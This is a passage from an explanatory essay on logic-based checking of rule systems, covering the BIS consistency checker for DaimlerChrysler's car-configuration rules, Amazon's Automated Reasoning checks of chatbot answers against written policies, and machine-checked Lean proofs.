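BIS could also look for the kind of interference between rules that troubled XCON's maintainers. Suppose one rule adds option x if y or z is missing, another adds y if z is present, and a customer orders only z. If the rule for x runs first, the car ends up with x, y and z. If the rule for y runs first, y and z are both present when the program tries the rule for x, so x is never added. For each pair of rules, BIS tested whether each rule would still apply after the other had run. This test was stricter than necessary, since different sequences of rules can still produce the same car.

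The solver was not guaranteed to finish quickly on every formula. In practice, Sinz reports, proofs with more than 1,000 variables took less than a second, possibly because the conflicting rules always formed a small group. Sinz also describes a similar check on 41 rules in an IBM program that started and stopped large sets of applications. In that check, the researchers looked for sequences of actions that looped.

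### From a contradiction to an error

When nobody can order option 030, someone who maintains 821 rules needs to know which of them conflict. BIS therefore removed rules, and parts of rules, as long as the remainder was still contradictory. For option 030, this left three rules. In the 50 alerts that Sinz and colleagues tested, the method cut the number of rules by about 99% each time, in one case from 1,142 to four. None of the remaining contradictions involved more than 13 variables.

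No one could have found the contradiction by reading all the rules, but once BIS had picked out a few, those were readable enough for a specialist to decide what was wrong. According to *Detection of Inconsistencies in Complex Product Configuration Data Using Extended Propositional SAT-Checking* (Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, 2001), the staff could then correct the rules, change the car, or decide that the inconsistency was an intended exception.

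The second outcome did occur. BIS reported that no valid order could include a certain option. The rules described the design accurately, but the designers had made a mistake, and the configuration was physically impossible.

Sinz and colleagues do not say how many errors BIS found in total. They used the 50 alerts to test its explanations, and some alerts were false alarms about situations that Dialog or a later stage of production handled. They admit that the real errors were "somewhat esoteric", as one would expect in rules experienced staff had already checked, but say that some would still have been costly.

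When BIS found no errors, that result was reliable only if its model of Dialog was accurate. No document described how Dialog, a COBOL program, interpreted its rules, and the researchers had built the model largely from long conversations with staff. DaimlerChrysler's staff pointed out that Dialog was also only a model of the design drawings and might be just as defective. Users could ask BIS any question they could write as a formula, but few did, so most checks covered only the questions its developers had thought to build in.

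In 2003 the company did not yet use BIS routinely. Walter (2018), in *SAT-based Analysis, (Re-)Configuration & Optimization in the Context of Automotive Product Documentation*, reports that Daimler put this kind of checking into operational use after 2005 and that other German premium carmakers followed. By then a single type of car could have up to 10⁸⁰ valid configurations. The carmakers' continued use of such checks is better evidence that they were worthwhile than the few errors described in 2003.

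### Checking chatbots against written policies

Companies now apply the same idea to the answers of language models. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services made Automated Reasoning checks generally available. A customer supplies a written policy, such as an employer's rules on leave, and a language model translates it into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, the system translates the answer into logic too and tests whether it agrees with the rules. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is its own best-case figure.

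The translation cannot be exact, even when the logical step is, and King's plan to turn scientific papers into rules had the same weakness. Suppose a policy gives parental leave to staff "after a year of service", and the translation counts the year from the contract date instead of the first day of work. The solver will then approve wrong answers for some employees, each with a valid proof. Someone who knows the policy still has to read the translated rules, which is easier for a short leave policy than for a hospital's treatment guidelines.

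### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics provides the clearest example of how something can be reliable without being readable. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. In 2026 AI systems wrote many long proofs in Lean. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, discusses them in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Mathematicians can rely on such a proof without reading it if the theorem is the one they meant to prove. To check that, they still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

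This reverses the usual argument for symbolic AI. A proof can be reliable without anyone understanding it, because the checker can examine every step and the theorem states exactly what the proof has to establish. Expert systems rarely come with such an exact statement of what they have to achieve. No one could have stated as a theorem that MYCIN's advice was good, and "every option is available to some customer" covers only a small part of what a carmaker needs from its rules.

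Unlike mathematical definitions, the terms in a working rule base may also change meaning. The amiodarone reminder in Boston would have passed a check for conflicts, redundancy and rules that can never fire, because its only fault was an outdated drug code.
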